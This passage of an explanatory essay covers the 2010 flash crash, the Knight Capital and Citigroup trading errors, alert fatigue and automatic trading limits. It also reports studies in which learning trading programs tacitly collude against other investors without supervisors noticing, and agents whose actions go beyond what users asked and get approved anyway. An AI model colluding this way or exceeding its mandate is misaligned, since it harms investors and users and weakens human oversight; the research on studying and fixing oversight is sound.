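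The pause was designed to stop a chain of "stop orders", which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain that the exchange's software pauses trading if these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause, traders can add, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a new starting price. The exchange's chairman, Duffy (2010), testified to the Senate that this price was 1,056.75 on 6 May and that the E-mini rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

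### Selling that speeds itself up

The fund's algorithm treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and the algorithm's own sales added to the volume.

A simple model shows how this can run away. Let S be the number of contracts the algorithm sells in a minute and V the total volume in that minute. Suppose other trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells leads to m contracts of trading in all, because the first buyer sells it to a second, who sells it to a third, and so on. Then:

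- S this minute = 0.09 × V last minute
- V this minute = 10,000 + m × S this minute

The table gives the algorithm's sales for three values of m, starting from a volume of 10,000.

| Minute | m = 2 | m = 8 | m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,062 | 1,548 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 1,091 | 2,015 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 1,096 | 2,350 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 1,097 | 2,592 | 5,280 |
| Eventually | 1,098 | 3,214 | No limit |

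The feedback has little effect if each contract changes hands only twice, but if each changes hands eight times, the algorithm ends up selling more than three times as fast as it began. Above about 11 times (1 ÷ 0.09), each minute's selling creates enough volume to make the algorithm sell even more in the next, until it has nothing left to sell.

In the real market, m changed from minute to minute and other investors were selling too. But the regulators found that the algorithm sold faster as volume rose, before longer-term buyers had absorbed what it had already sold.

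The figures also show that heavy selling alone doesn't crash a market. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the remaining 40,000 in the six minutes after it, while the price was rising. It sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, but by then more people and programs were willing to buy.

### What the high-frequency traders did

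Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, with a code for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day but never held much. They classified the 16 busiest of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on 6 May or the earlier days, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Neither group could have absorbed an order for 75,000 contracts, and no firm trading the E-mini was obliged to try.

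These limits explain why the high-frequency traders started to pass contracts around. Under a rule like Avellaneda and Stoikov's, a firm that holds too much lowers its prices until somebody takes the surplus. This works well for one firm, but if all the firms hold too much at once, each sells to the next at a lower price, and the next soon wants to sell too. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect.

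Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change during the fall in how the high-frequency traders' holdings moved with the price, but the slower market makers' pattern did change. On ordinary days the high-frequency traders already behaved more like the winners of the London races than like traditional market makers, who buy as the price falls. They made 34% of all purchases that took an existing offer, but 58% of such purchases among the last 100 contracts before the price rose, when they were buying what was left at the old price.

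In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The published paper is milder, saying mainly that these traders didn't change their trading pattern during the crash. Both can be true, because the same trading pattern can do little harm on a quiet day and much more when buyers are scarce.

Long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and a different group bought most of the excess. These traders probably bought cheap E-minis while selling the matching shares or index funds. This supported the futures price but also spread the fall from Chicago to the stock market.

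### The dispute over Navinder Sarao

The regulators blamed the combination of the large sell order and an already strained market. The data company Nanex objected that the fund's algorithm had only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would have put much less pressure on the price. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the fund's own trading records and found that about half of its orders were to sell immediately at whatever price was available.

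In 2015 the US Justice Department and the CFTC alleged another cause. They accused Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, of "spoofing", or placing orders he meant to cancel. They said he kept large sell orders in the E-mini's order book at prices slightly too high to trade. Other traders might take such orders as a sign that many people wanted to sell, and lower their own prices. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year's home confinement.

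Sarao's plea doesn't settle whether his orders caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, examined the E-mini's order book to the millisecond. In the hour before the crash, sell orders piled up well away from the current price, consistent with the allegations. But the researchers found little or no relationship between such distant order imbalances and later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and think the regulators' original explanation is enough.

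They can't rule him out completely, because some firms' algorithms may have been tracking those distant orders, and nobody outside the firms knows what the algorithms were programmed to do. But the evidence that the fund's order contributed is stronger, because it involved real sales and was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year.

Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the five-second pause ended the crash. During the fall, reports of trades in a large index fund reached the market later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately after. Traders may have returned because they could now tell which prices were out of date. The researchers call this idea preliminary, and the regulators did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash. The pause and the labels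 came so close together that it may be impossible to separate their effects.

### What human judgement did that day

The most important human decision, how to carry out the sale, was probably made before 2:32. Within the previous year, the same fund company had sold a similar number of E-minis using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts that way took more than five hours, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. Someone could have prevented this without having to act faster than the software, by choosing a different algorithm or setting a minimum price for this one.

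At about 2:45, many firms' systems for trading individual shares stopped automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Staff then had to decide whether to switch them back on or withdraw from the market. They told regulators they had considered whether the prices were real or a data error, how much more their firms could afford to lose, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades. If a firm had bought a share and resold it, a cancellation could undo one trade and leave the other in place. Some staff also feared that a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't yet heard about.

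A firm that couldn't answer these questions had good reason to stay out of the market, but a significant number of firms left at once. Others switched to manual trading and could cover only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

In some shares, the only bids left were "stub quotes", prices such as one cent that market makers post just to satisfy a duty to quote. Brokers' systems kept sending customers' orders to sell at the best available price, which was now as low as one cent. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later, according to a report that Aldrich and colleagues quote. Across the market, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40.

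Human judgement helped end this second stage of the crash. As staff checked their data and found no catastrophe, they returned to the market, and by about 3 pm most shares were trading at sensible prices. The E-mini's rebound is harder to attribute to human judgement, because although a trader already watching the screen could have sent a buy order during the five-second pause, nobody could have investigated much in that time.

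That evening, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel every trade made at least 60% away from the stock's 2:40 price. The rule covered someone who had sold Accenture for a cent, but not someone who had sold a share at half its 2:40 price. Many traders complained that the process was opaque. Uncertainty about cancellations had also given them a reason to stay out of the market when buyers were most needed.

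### Programs that learn to hold back

People wrote the trading rules that interacted badly in 2010. A program that learns its own strategy could produce an unwanted result that isn't in any rule. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that simulated trading programs can learn to earn more than competition would allow, without any agreement, communication or intent.

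Their simulated market contains several speculators with private information about an asset's value. Yang (2025), in slides commenting on the paper, describes it as an endlessly repeated version of a 1985 model by Albert Kyle. Speculators in this model trade cautiously, because a large order moves the price and reveals what they know. Other people trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, which adds random noise to the price.

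Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that learn by trial and error. The programs use a method called Q-learning. Each one keeps a score for every order size in every situation, and updates it after each round:

- new score = (1 − a) × old score + a × (profit + b × best score in the next situation)

Here, a is how fast the program learns and b is how much weight it gives to the future. The program usually picks the order with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random, less often as time goes on.

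Suppose two programs both detect that a share is worth 12 pence more than its price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by a penny, and both pay the price that results from their combined orders.

| Orders | Price rise | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete: 4,000 each | 8p | £160 each |
| Both hold back: 3,000 each | 6p | £180 each |
| One holds back, one doesn't: 3,000 and 4,500 | 7.5p | £135 and £202.50 |

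Both programs make more if they both hold back, but each has an incentive to order 4,500. Human traders might secretly agree to hold back. Fair Observer summarises the two ways the programs can do so without an agreement.

One way the programs can react to one another is through a price trigger. They can't observe each other's orders, but they can observe the price. If it rises by 7.5 pence instead of 6, both respond by competing for a while. A program that places a larger order gains £22.50 once and then loses £20 in each round of competition, so two rounds are enough to make the larger order unprofitable. Each program only has to learn that a large order today tends to come before poor profits tomorrow, which doesn't require any concept of punishment.

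Price triggers don't work in a noisy market. If random trades regularly move the price by 10 pence, neither program can detect from the price whether the other has ordered too much.

The other route is a shared learning error, which works even with a lot of noise. Suppose one program orders 3,000 shares and the other tries 4,000, which would normally earn the second program £200. If random buying pushes the price up by another 10 pence, the second program loses £200 instead. It then gives the larger order a low score and rarely tries it again, so the score may never be corrected. If random selling had lowered the price by 10 pence, the program would have made £600 and kept placing the larger order, and later results would soon have brought the score down to a realistic level.

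This error affects larger orders more because their profits vary more. Programs that learn in the same way therefore all become too cautious, which happens to raise their joint profits. They would compete harder if they modelled the market more accurately.

In both cases other investors lose. In the example, the price moves 6 pence towards the share's true value instead of 8, so people who sell to the programs get less for their shares, and everyone else gets a less accurate price. A supervisor at either firm would probably notice nothing wrong, because the firm's program has sent no messages to its rival, has stayed within its limits and is profitable.

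### From the simulation to a real market

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so it can't occur without agreement or intent. This is a reasonable point about language or law, but it doesn't refute the economic finding, since the investors on the other side lose the same amount whether the programs agreed to hold back or learned to.

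A bigger problem is that the simulated market is much simpler than a real one. The programs have time to learn in a stable setting, against rivals that learn in much the same way. Real firms use different methods and data, and they change their software often. High profits also attract competitors. If a third firm in the example had the same information and ordered 3,000 shares, the price would rise by 9 pence and those first two firms would make £90 each instead of £180. The original two could keep their advantage only if the newcomer also learned to hold back.

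The simulations show that collusive profits are possible without communication, but not that trading firms earn them today. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to know which firms use this kind of learning and compare prices before and after they adopted it. Firms don't publish that information.

### Do AI agents herd?

Traders herd when they copy others and ignore their own information. Regulators worry that AI agents might do this quickly and all at once, which could turn a modest fall in prices into a crash.

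Whether herding makes sense depends on how the price responds. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth £100 or nothing, and each trader gets a private clue that is right 70% of the time. The first trader gets a good clue and buys at £50. Everyone can work out what her clue was, so the price rises to £70. If the second trader has a bad clue, the two clues cancel out and the share is worth £50 to him, so he should follow his own clue and sell. But if the price stays at £50 and the first two traders both buy, the share is worth £70 to a third trader even if her clue is bad. She should buy too, and so should everyone after her, whatever their clues.

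Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had large language models make the trading decisions from classic laboratory experiments on herding. The models herded less than the human participants had. They relied mainly on their private information and made more rational decisions overall, which suggests that AI advice could make some price bubbles less likely.

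However, when the researchers explicitly told the models to maximise profit, they could get them to herd in situations where copying others is profitable. A trading firm would very likely give its agent that instruction. The models had also picked up some human biases.

Agents can also move together without copying each other. Suppose 100 firms use unrelated models, and each model has a 10% chance of selling on a given day. About ten firms will sell on a typical day, and half of them almost never will. If all 100 use the same model with the same data, they will all sell on about one day in ten. An experiment that tests whether agents follow the crowd wouldn't detect this, because every agent would be relying on its own information. Similarly, many of the firms that withdrew in May 2010 had set limits that stopped their systems at about the same time.

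The Bank of England is working with other countries' authorities on simulations of when AI trading agents might herd. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor adds that the work could explore whether the agents' goals should take public policy into account (Breeden, 2026). An agent might, for example, give up some profit to avoid selling into a falling market. But its firm would bear that cost alone, while competitors shared the benefit of a calmer market.

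Breeden wrote in April that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow rapidly.

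## Why human supervisors miss failures

In the flash crash, many firms could say that their own software had worked as intended. The problems at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 each began inside a single firm, whose staff had emails or on-screen warnings about the problem before the losses began. Staff still took 45 minutes to stop it at Knight and 14 minutes at Citigroup.

### Knight Capital's old code

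The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight Capital had written code to take part. The code was for the firm's order router, which splits parent orders into child orders and sends them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) sets out the regulator's findings on what went wrong.

The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg's child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 Knight meant to delete Power Peg, and it reused the order marker that had turned Power Peg on to turn on the new code.

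From 27 July, Knight's technicians copied the new code onto the router's eight servers in stages, but one technician missed a server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check. On that server, the marker would still turn on Power Peg, which no longer had a way to stop.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before trading opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read messages of that kind. Someone who read the first one and knew what Power Peg was would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it lost the firm any money.

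When the market opened, seven of Knight's eight servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded these parent orders as filled but didn't send that information to the router. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

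### What Knight's staff saw and did

When the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in one account on the firm's main risk-monitoring screen. But the account temporarily held trades from several sources, including those that the firm's systems couldn't match to an order, so staff couldn't quickly find out where the position came from.

Knight had set a limit of $2 million for that account, and the unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. The screen didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them, and it gave no alarm when an account exceeded its limit. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong that morning. Because Knight hadn't connected the screen to the router, orders kept going out however large the position became.

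The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. To try to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Suspecting the new code was sensible, since the trouble started on the day it went live. But incoming orders still carried the marker, which now turned on Power Peg on those seven servers too. The SEC found that this made the problem worse but did not estimate by how much. If the servers shared the orders equally, up to eight times as many could have gone wrong.

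The SEC concluded that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Suppose a manager thinks there is a probability p that the router is faulty. A shutdown costs C in lost business. If the router is faulty, leaving it on costs L a minute for the t minutes it takes to investigate. Disconnecting first is cheaper when:

- p × L × t > C

If L is $10 million a minute, t is five minutes and a needless shutdown costs $1 million, the manager should disconnect whenever she thinks the chance of a fault is above 2%. Few people would do this calculation during a crisis, and most want to understand a problem before acting drastically. A firm can do the calculation in advance and turn the result into a rule.

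Knight had already received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data from a weekend exercise to set real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Its compliance staff mostly listed the controls the firm already had and confirmed that they worked, which couldn't reveal missing controls.

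### Citigroup's $444 billion order

At Citigroup, a person made the mistake and an execution algorithm carried it out as instructed. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a tool for assembling the basket wasn't available that morning, so the trader entered the order directly. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the basket's value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to roughly $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

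The trader checked the order but looked only at a field that relied on an outside data feed. Several other fields on the screen showed the order's true value. The feed was down, so the software multiplied a default price of −1 by 58 million and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The list mixed hard blocks, which stopped 58 of the orders, with soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading to the end. At two seconds a line, reading them all would have taken:

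- 711 × 2 seconds = 1,422 seconds, or about 24 minutes

Even a patient trader would have learned less than expected. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also investigated. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing data, it read only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". ("Wave notional" is the bank's term for the total value.)

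The number of warnings can't be the whole explanation, though. The trader clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, a final confirmation that displayed the total left after the hard blocks. That total was about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell.

The trader approved both pop-ups in May 2022 without catching the error, probably partly out of habit. After a smaller mistake on a similar Citigroup desk in November 2020, a trader explained that the warning pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. In August 2020, the bank's internal auditors had found that managers in a related business weren't monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks in the same order system.

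### Fourteen minutes on the monitoring desks

Citigroup also had staff whose job was to watch orders after traders had sent them.

| London time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:48 | The desk that monitors the bank's own algorithmic orders hands over to another desk because of planned leave |
| 8:54 | The trader enters the order |
| 8:56 | The trader dismisses the warnings and confirms |
| 8:56:40 to 8:56:46 | 284 alerts about very large orders appear on the monitoring screen |
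| 9:07 | The trader notices a strange position in another system |
| 9:10:30 | The trader cancels the order, after several attempts |
| 9:31 | A separate risk team emails the covering desk |
| About 1:30 pm | The risk team, having had no reply, follows up |

The covering desk normally handled outside clients' orders. The screen showed 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million and all linked to one trader, but the desk didn't raise the alarm. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. When clients asked why, the desk called the bank's trading desks and searched the news for a cause, while its own monitoring screen listed an enormous sale by Citigroup.

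The risk team was watching for signs of a disorderly market. Other controls had suspended many of the orders and generated 234 alerts, but the team's system filtered out 226 of them. The team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

The trader found the error at 9:07, while using a risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The system should have shown a position of about plus $1.1 billion, but it showed minus $800 million, and the figure was growing fast. The trader had also compared an expected number with a displayed one before entering the order, but the second comparison revealed the error because the displayed number was correct.

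Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. The damage could have been far greater if software had not blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion. The algorithm was also spreading the sales over the day to match the day's average price. If it had sent everything to the exchanges at once, the 14 minutes the trader took would have been much too long.

### Two real alerts in 2,000

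Neither firm was short of messages. Suppose a monitoring desk receives 2,000 alerts a day, two of them real, and each takes a minute to check:

- 2,000 × 1 minute = 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours

If a system raises 2,000 alerts, two of them real, and each takes a minute to check, checking them all would fill more than four eight-hour shifts. A reviewer could check 480 in one shift, or 24% of them. If he picked them at random, he would have about a 6% chance of finding both real alerts and a 58% chance of finding neither. He would also learn that dismissing an alert is almost always correct, since someone who dismissed all 2,000 without reading them would be right 99.9% of the time.

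Combining alerts that have the same cause would often help a firm more than hiring more people. At a minute each, Citigroup's 284 alerts would have taken nearly five hours to check, and they all came from one mistake. A single message that one trader was selling $189 billion would have taken a few seconds to read. Sorting alerts by size would help too. Citigroup had recognised in 2018, after a $2.7 million loss, that staff worked through alerts in sequence because its monitoring system didn't sort them by size.

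Filtering is riskier. The risk team's filter cut its workload by 97%, but the alerts it removed covered most of the money.

### Why watching is so hard

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described these problems in industrial plants and aircraft long before high-frequency trading. She cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and people don't watch a system closely after it has worked well for a long time. Some managers made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

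In May 2021, Citigroup's software began sending orders for one share at about 600 a second. A bug had switched off the check for duplicate orders, so the monitoring staff got no alert. The exchange discovered the problem. Citigroup took up to 18 minutes to cancel the parent order, and by then the software had generated more than a million child orders.

A supervisor who takes over also needs to know what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. At Citigroup, the covering desk took charge eight minutes before the order arrived, and it also had its usual clients to look after.

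Bainbridge's best-known argument is that an expert who spends years watching a machine do his old job gradually loses the ability to do it. He has to take over only when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. The first generation of supervisors can rely on what they learned by doing the work themselves, but the next generation never did it. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their supervisors get the least practice.

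Knight and Citigroup are weak evidence for this part of her argument. The regulators blamed missing procedures, missing limits and bad screens, and didn't identify lost skill as a cause. Knight's staff may well have forgotten how Power Peg worked after nine years without using it, but staff at any firm can forget how its old code works.

The cases better fit another of Bainbridge's points, that a supervisor who can't check each of the software's decisions as it happens can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She thought that failures that develop within a few seconds needed a reliable automatic response. She wrote that if nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the process should not be built.

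### Do experts trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and check less because the machine is there. It can make someone miss a fault because no alarm went off, or follow wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on this bias and on complacency, a decline in how well people monitor a machine. They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as clients' questions did on Citigroup's covering desk. Complacency affected both experts and beginners, and practice alone didn't eliminate it.

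Later research suggests that automation bias is weaker among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about and had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their expertise. Three other studies of experts on realistic tasks found only weak evidence of bias.

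Experiments on paid volunteers probably exaggerate how often a trader would accept a bad result, because volunteers lack a trader's expertise and stake in the outcome. Still, Citigroup's trader had both and mistakenly approved a $196 billion sale.

### Experiments on approving an AI's work

Recent experiments with AI agents test approval more directly than the trading cases can, because the researchers know in advance which results are wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise an agent that wrote short computer programs. Some programs contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. The participants knew that passing the checks didn't guarantee a correct program, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 these faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

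How long people spent on a task was a better sign of whether they had fixed the hidden fault than how confident they were. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the figures don't prove that slower checking finds more faults. But the results suggest that a manager would learn little by asking supervisors how sure they are.

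An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a program that had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people approve more carefully when they have fewer requests. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action individually let through about 40% of those seven. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for types of action, such as spending money. Their rules cut the average number of requests from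 18 to about 11, but they let through about 60% of the seven.

The second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so careless rules don't explain most of those actions. This suggests that fewer interruptions don't necessarily make people more careful, although some participants may have been happy with what the agent proposed. The participants also had no money or files of their own at risk.

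Users often stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have both called approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing without looking, a core vulnerability.

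### What helps people notice

*Illusion of Control* concludes from Knight and the flash crash that human oversight of high-speed trading is often illusory, and proposes automatic safeguards that refer only ambiguous cases to people. Citigroup's figures partly support this, since software stopped about 94% of the mistaken order. But people ended both the Knight and Citigroup incidents. The Citigroup trader cancelled another $24.6 billion of orders that were not suspended at the time. Citigroup's automatic safeguards also depended on people to maintain them. One suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Staff had loosened its limit from 5% to 15% during the market panic of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change until after the incident.

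People can also get better at catching faults. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants learned after the first three programs how they had done, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than feedback. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that a firm should choose supervisors who know the work itself as well as the tool.

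Supervisors keep that knowledge by using it. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that periodically handing control back to people can prevent complacency. Nobody can trade by hand at 1,500 orders a second, but staff can rehearse the decision to disconnect. Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies, because a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Knight's staff would have gained more from practising how to stop a router they didn't understand than from a drill about Power Peg.

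Firms can also test their supervisors by planting known errors to see whether they catch them, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests. If a desk has only two real alerts a day, its manager may wait months to learn how many it misses. With ten planted alerts a day, she would have 200 results after 20 working days. If the desk missed 60 of them, she could estimate its miss rate at about 30%, give or take 6 percentage points. Checking the extra alerts would take only ten minutes a day. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep people attentive, because they would stop trusting it. Planted alerts largely avoid this problem if staff know about the tests and learn afterwards which alerts were planted.

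Supervisors can only catch failures if their job is possible to do. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check everything and found it frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers and the system's known weaknesses. They also wanted a clear description of their responsibilities, which Citigroup's covering desk seems to have lacked.

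Clear authority to cancel orders also saves time. When Citigroup's software went out of control in 2021, the technicians asked another desk for approval before cancelling the order. At 600 orders a second, each minute of waiting would have added 36,000 orders.

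## Automatic limits on trading

In 2021 Citigroup's technicians had to ask another desk before they could cancel a runaway order. An automatic limit avoids that delay because people decide in advance when trading should stop. A risk manager who caps her firm's orders at £100,000 each applies her judgement to every future order without having to see it. She can spend a week choosing the figure and ask colleagues to challenge it. Software then applies the cap in millionths of a second, even if it doesn't suit that day's market.

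The table lists the main limits in roughly the sequence that a child order meets them.

| Limit | What it measures | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | How far an order's price is from the market price | Blocks the order |
| Maximum value and volume | The money or shares in one order | Blocks the order |
| Message limit | New orders, changes and cancellations in a set time | Stops further messages |
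| Repeated-execution throttle | How many times a strategy has run | Switches the strategy off |
| Capital limit | What the firm has at stake in total | Blocks new orders |
| Kill switch | Nothing by itself, since a person or another control triggers it | Cancels unfilled orders and stops new ones |
| Price band | How far a share has moved from its recent price | Prevents trades outside the band, then pauses the share |
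| Market-wide halt | How far an index has fallen since the previous close | Stops all share trading |

Exchanges set the last two under their regulators' supervision. The trading firm sets the rest. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which also applies in Britain, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have these limits. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that traders, risk managers and compliance staff should choose the pre-trade limits together, because they have different expertise and responsibilities.

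### Checks on a single order

If the best offer for a share is £10.05 and the price collar is 5%, the broker's system rejects any bid above about £10.55. A 5% collar would also have blocked the market maker's offer to sell shares worth 100 for 90.51, which resulted from a mistyped risk setting. A 9.5% collar, the width Knight Capital used, would have let that offer through.

Collars fail when the price they are measured from is wrong or keeps moving. If faulty software pushes a share up by 1% at a time and the collar moves with the price, no single order breaches it. The European rules therefore require a second check on prices over a longer period. Knight measured its collar from the price when its router received the parent order, so the collar didn't move with the price. But the SEC found that the collar didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening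 auction. All 212 orders behind Knight's loss were of that kind.

Limits on value and volume catch orders that are too large. The London pension fund's child order for 3,000 shares is worth about £30,000, so a £100,000 limit would stop it if someone added a zero. A firm needs both kinds of limit. If a trader orders 3,000 shares in the wrong company and they cost £500 each, the order is worth £1.5 million, and only the value limit will catch it. But a limit on the number of shares, unlike a value limit, works without a price, and Citigroup's price feed was down on the morning of its mistake.

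### Orders that look harmless one at a time

Knight's trades on 1 August 2012 averaged about 100 shares. A limit on the size of each order would have helped little, because the router's fault was sending too many orders.

A message limit can catch software stuck in a loop. But it is hard to set for a market maker, because a market maker's software sends the most messages when prices jump. If the limit also holds back cancellations, the firm's out-of-date offers stay in the order book, where faster competitors can take them.

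A repeated-execution throttle switches a strategy off after a preset number of runs, and under the European rules the strategy stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. That person is in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, because the strategy doesn't trade unless they act. But someone who restarts a strategy several times a day may soon do so without checking it first, as with Citigroup's pop-up warnings.

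ESMA also asks firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order. Knight's 212 parent orders were small orders from private investors, yet its router traded an average of nearly 1.9 million shares for each. A check on the total would have stopped the router as soon as it had filled each order. The counter that Knight moved in 2005 had performed this check, but it was part of the router's code, so a change to that code disabled it. A check outside the router would have been safer.

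### What the $2 million limit could have done

A capital limit caps what a firm, a trading desk or an account can have at stake. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but it hadn't linked the limit to the systems that sent orders. Counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning, its final positions came to $6.65 billion. If they built up at a steady rate over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, then:

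- $6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 ≈ $2.5 million of new positions a second
- $460 million ÷ 2,700 ≈ $170,000 of losses a second

| What stops the router | Time taken | Position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $2 million limit, linked to order entry | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
| A person who takes one minute | 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| A throttle at 1,000 trades per parent order | 2.4 minutes | $350 million | $24 million |
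| What happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The steady rate is an assumption, and the true rate was probably lower at first, because only one of the eight servers was faulty until Knight's staff tried to fix the problem. But even at an eighth of the average rate, the router would have reached the limit in under seven seconds. The early losses are probably overstated too, because Knight's own trading helped to move prices, by more than 10% in 37 of the shares, and a small position would have been cheaper to close.

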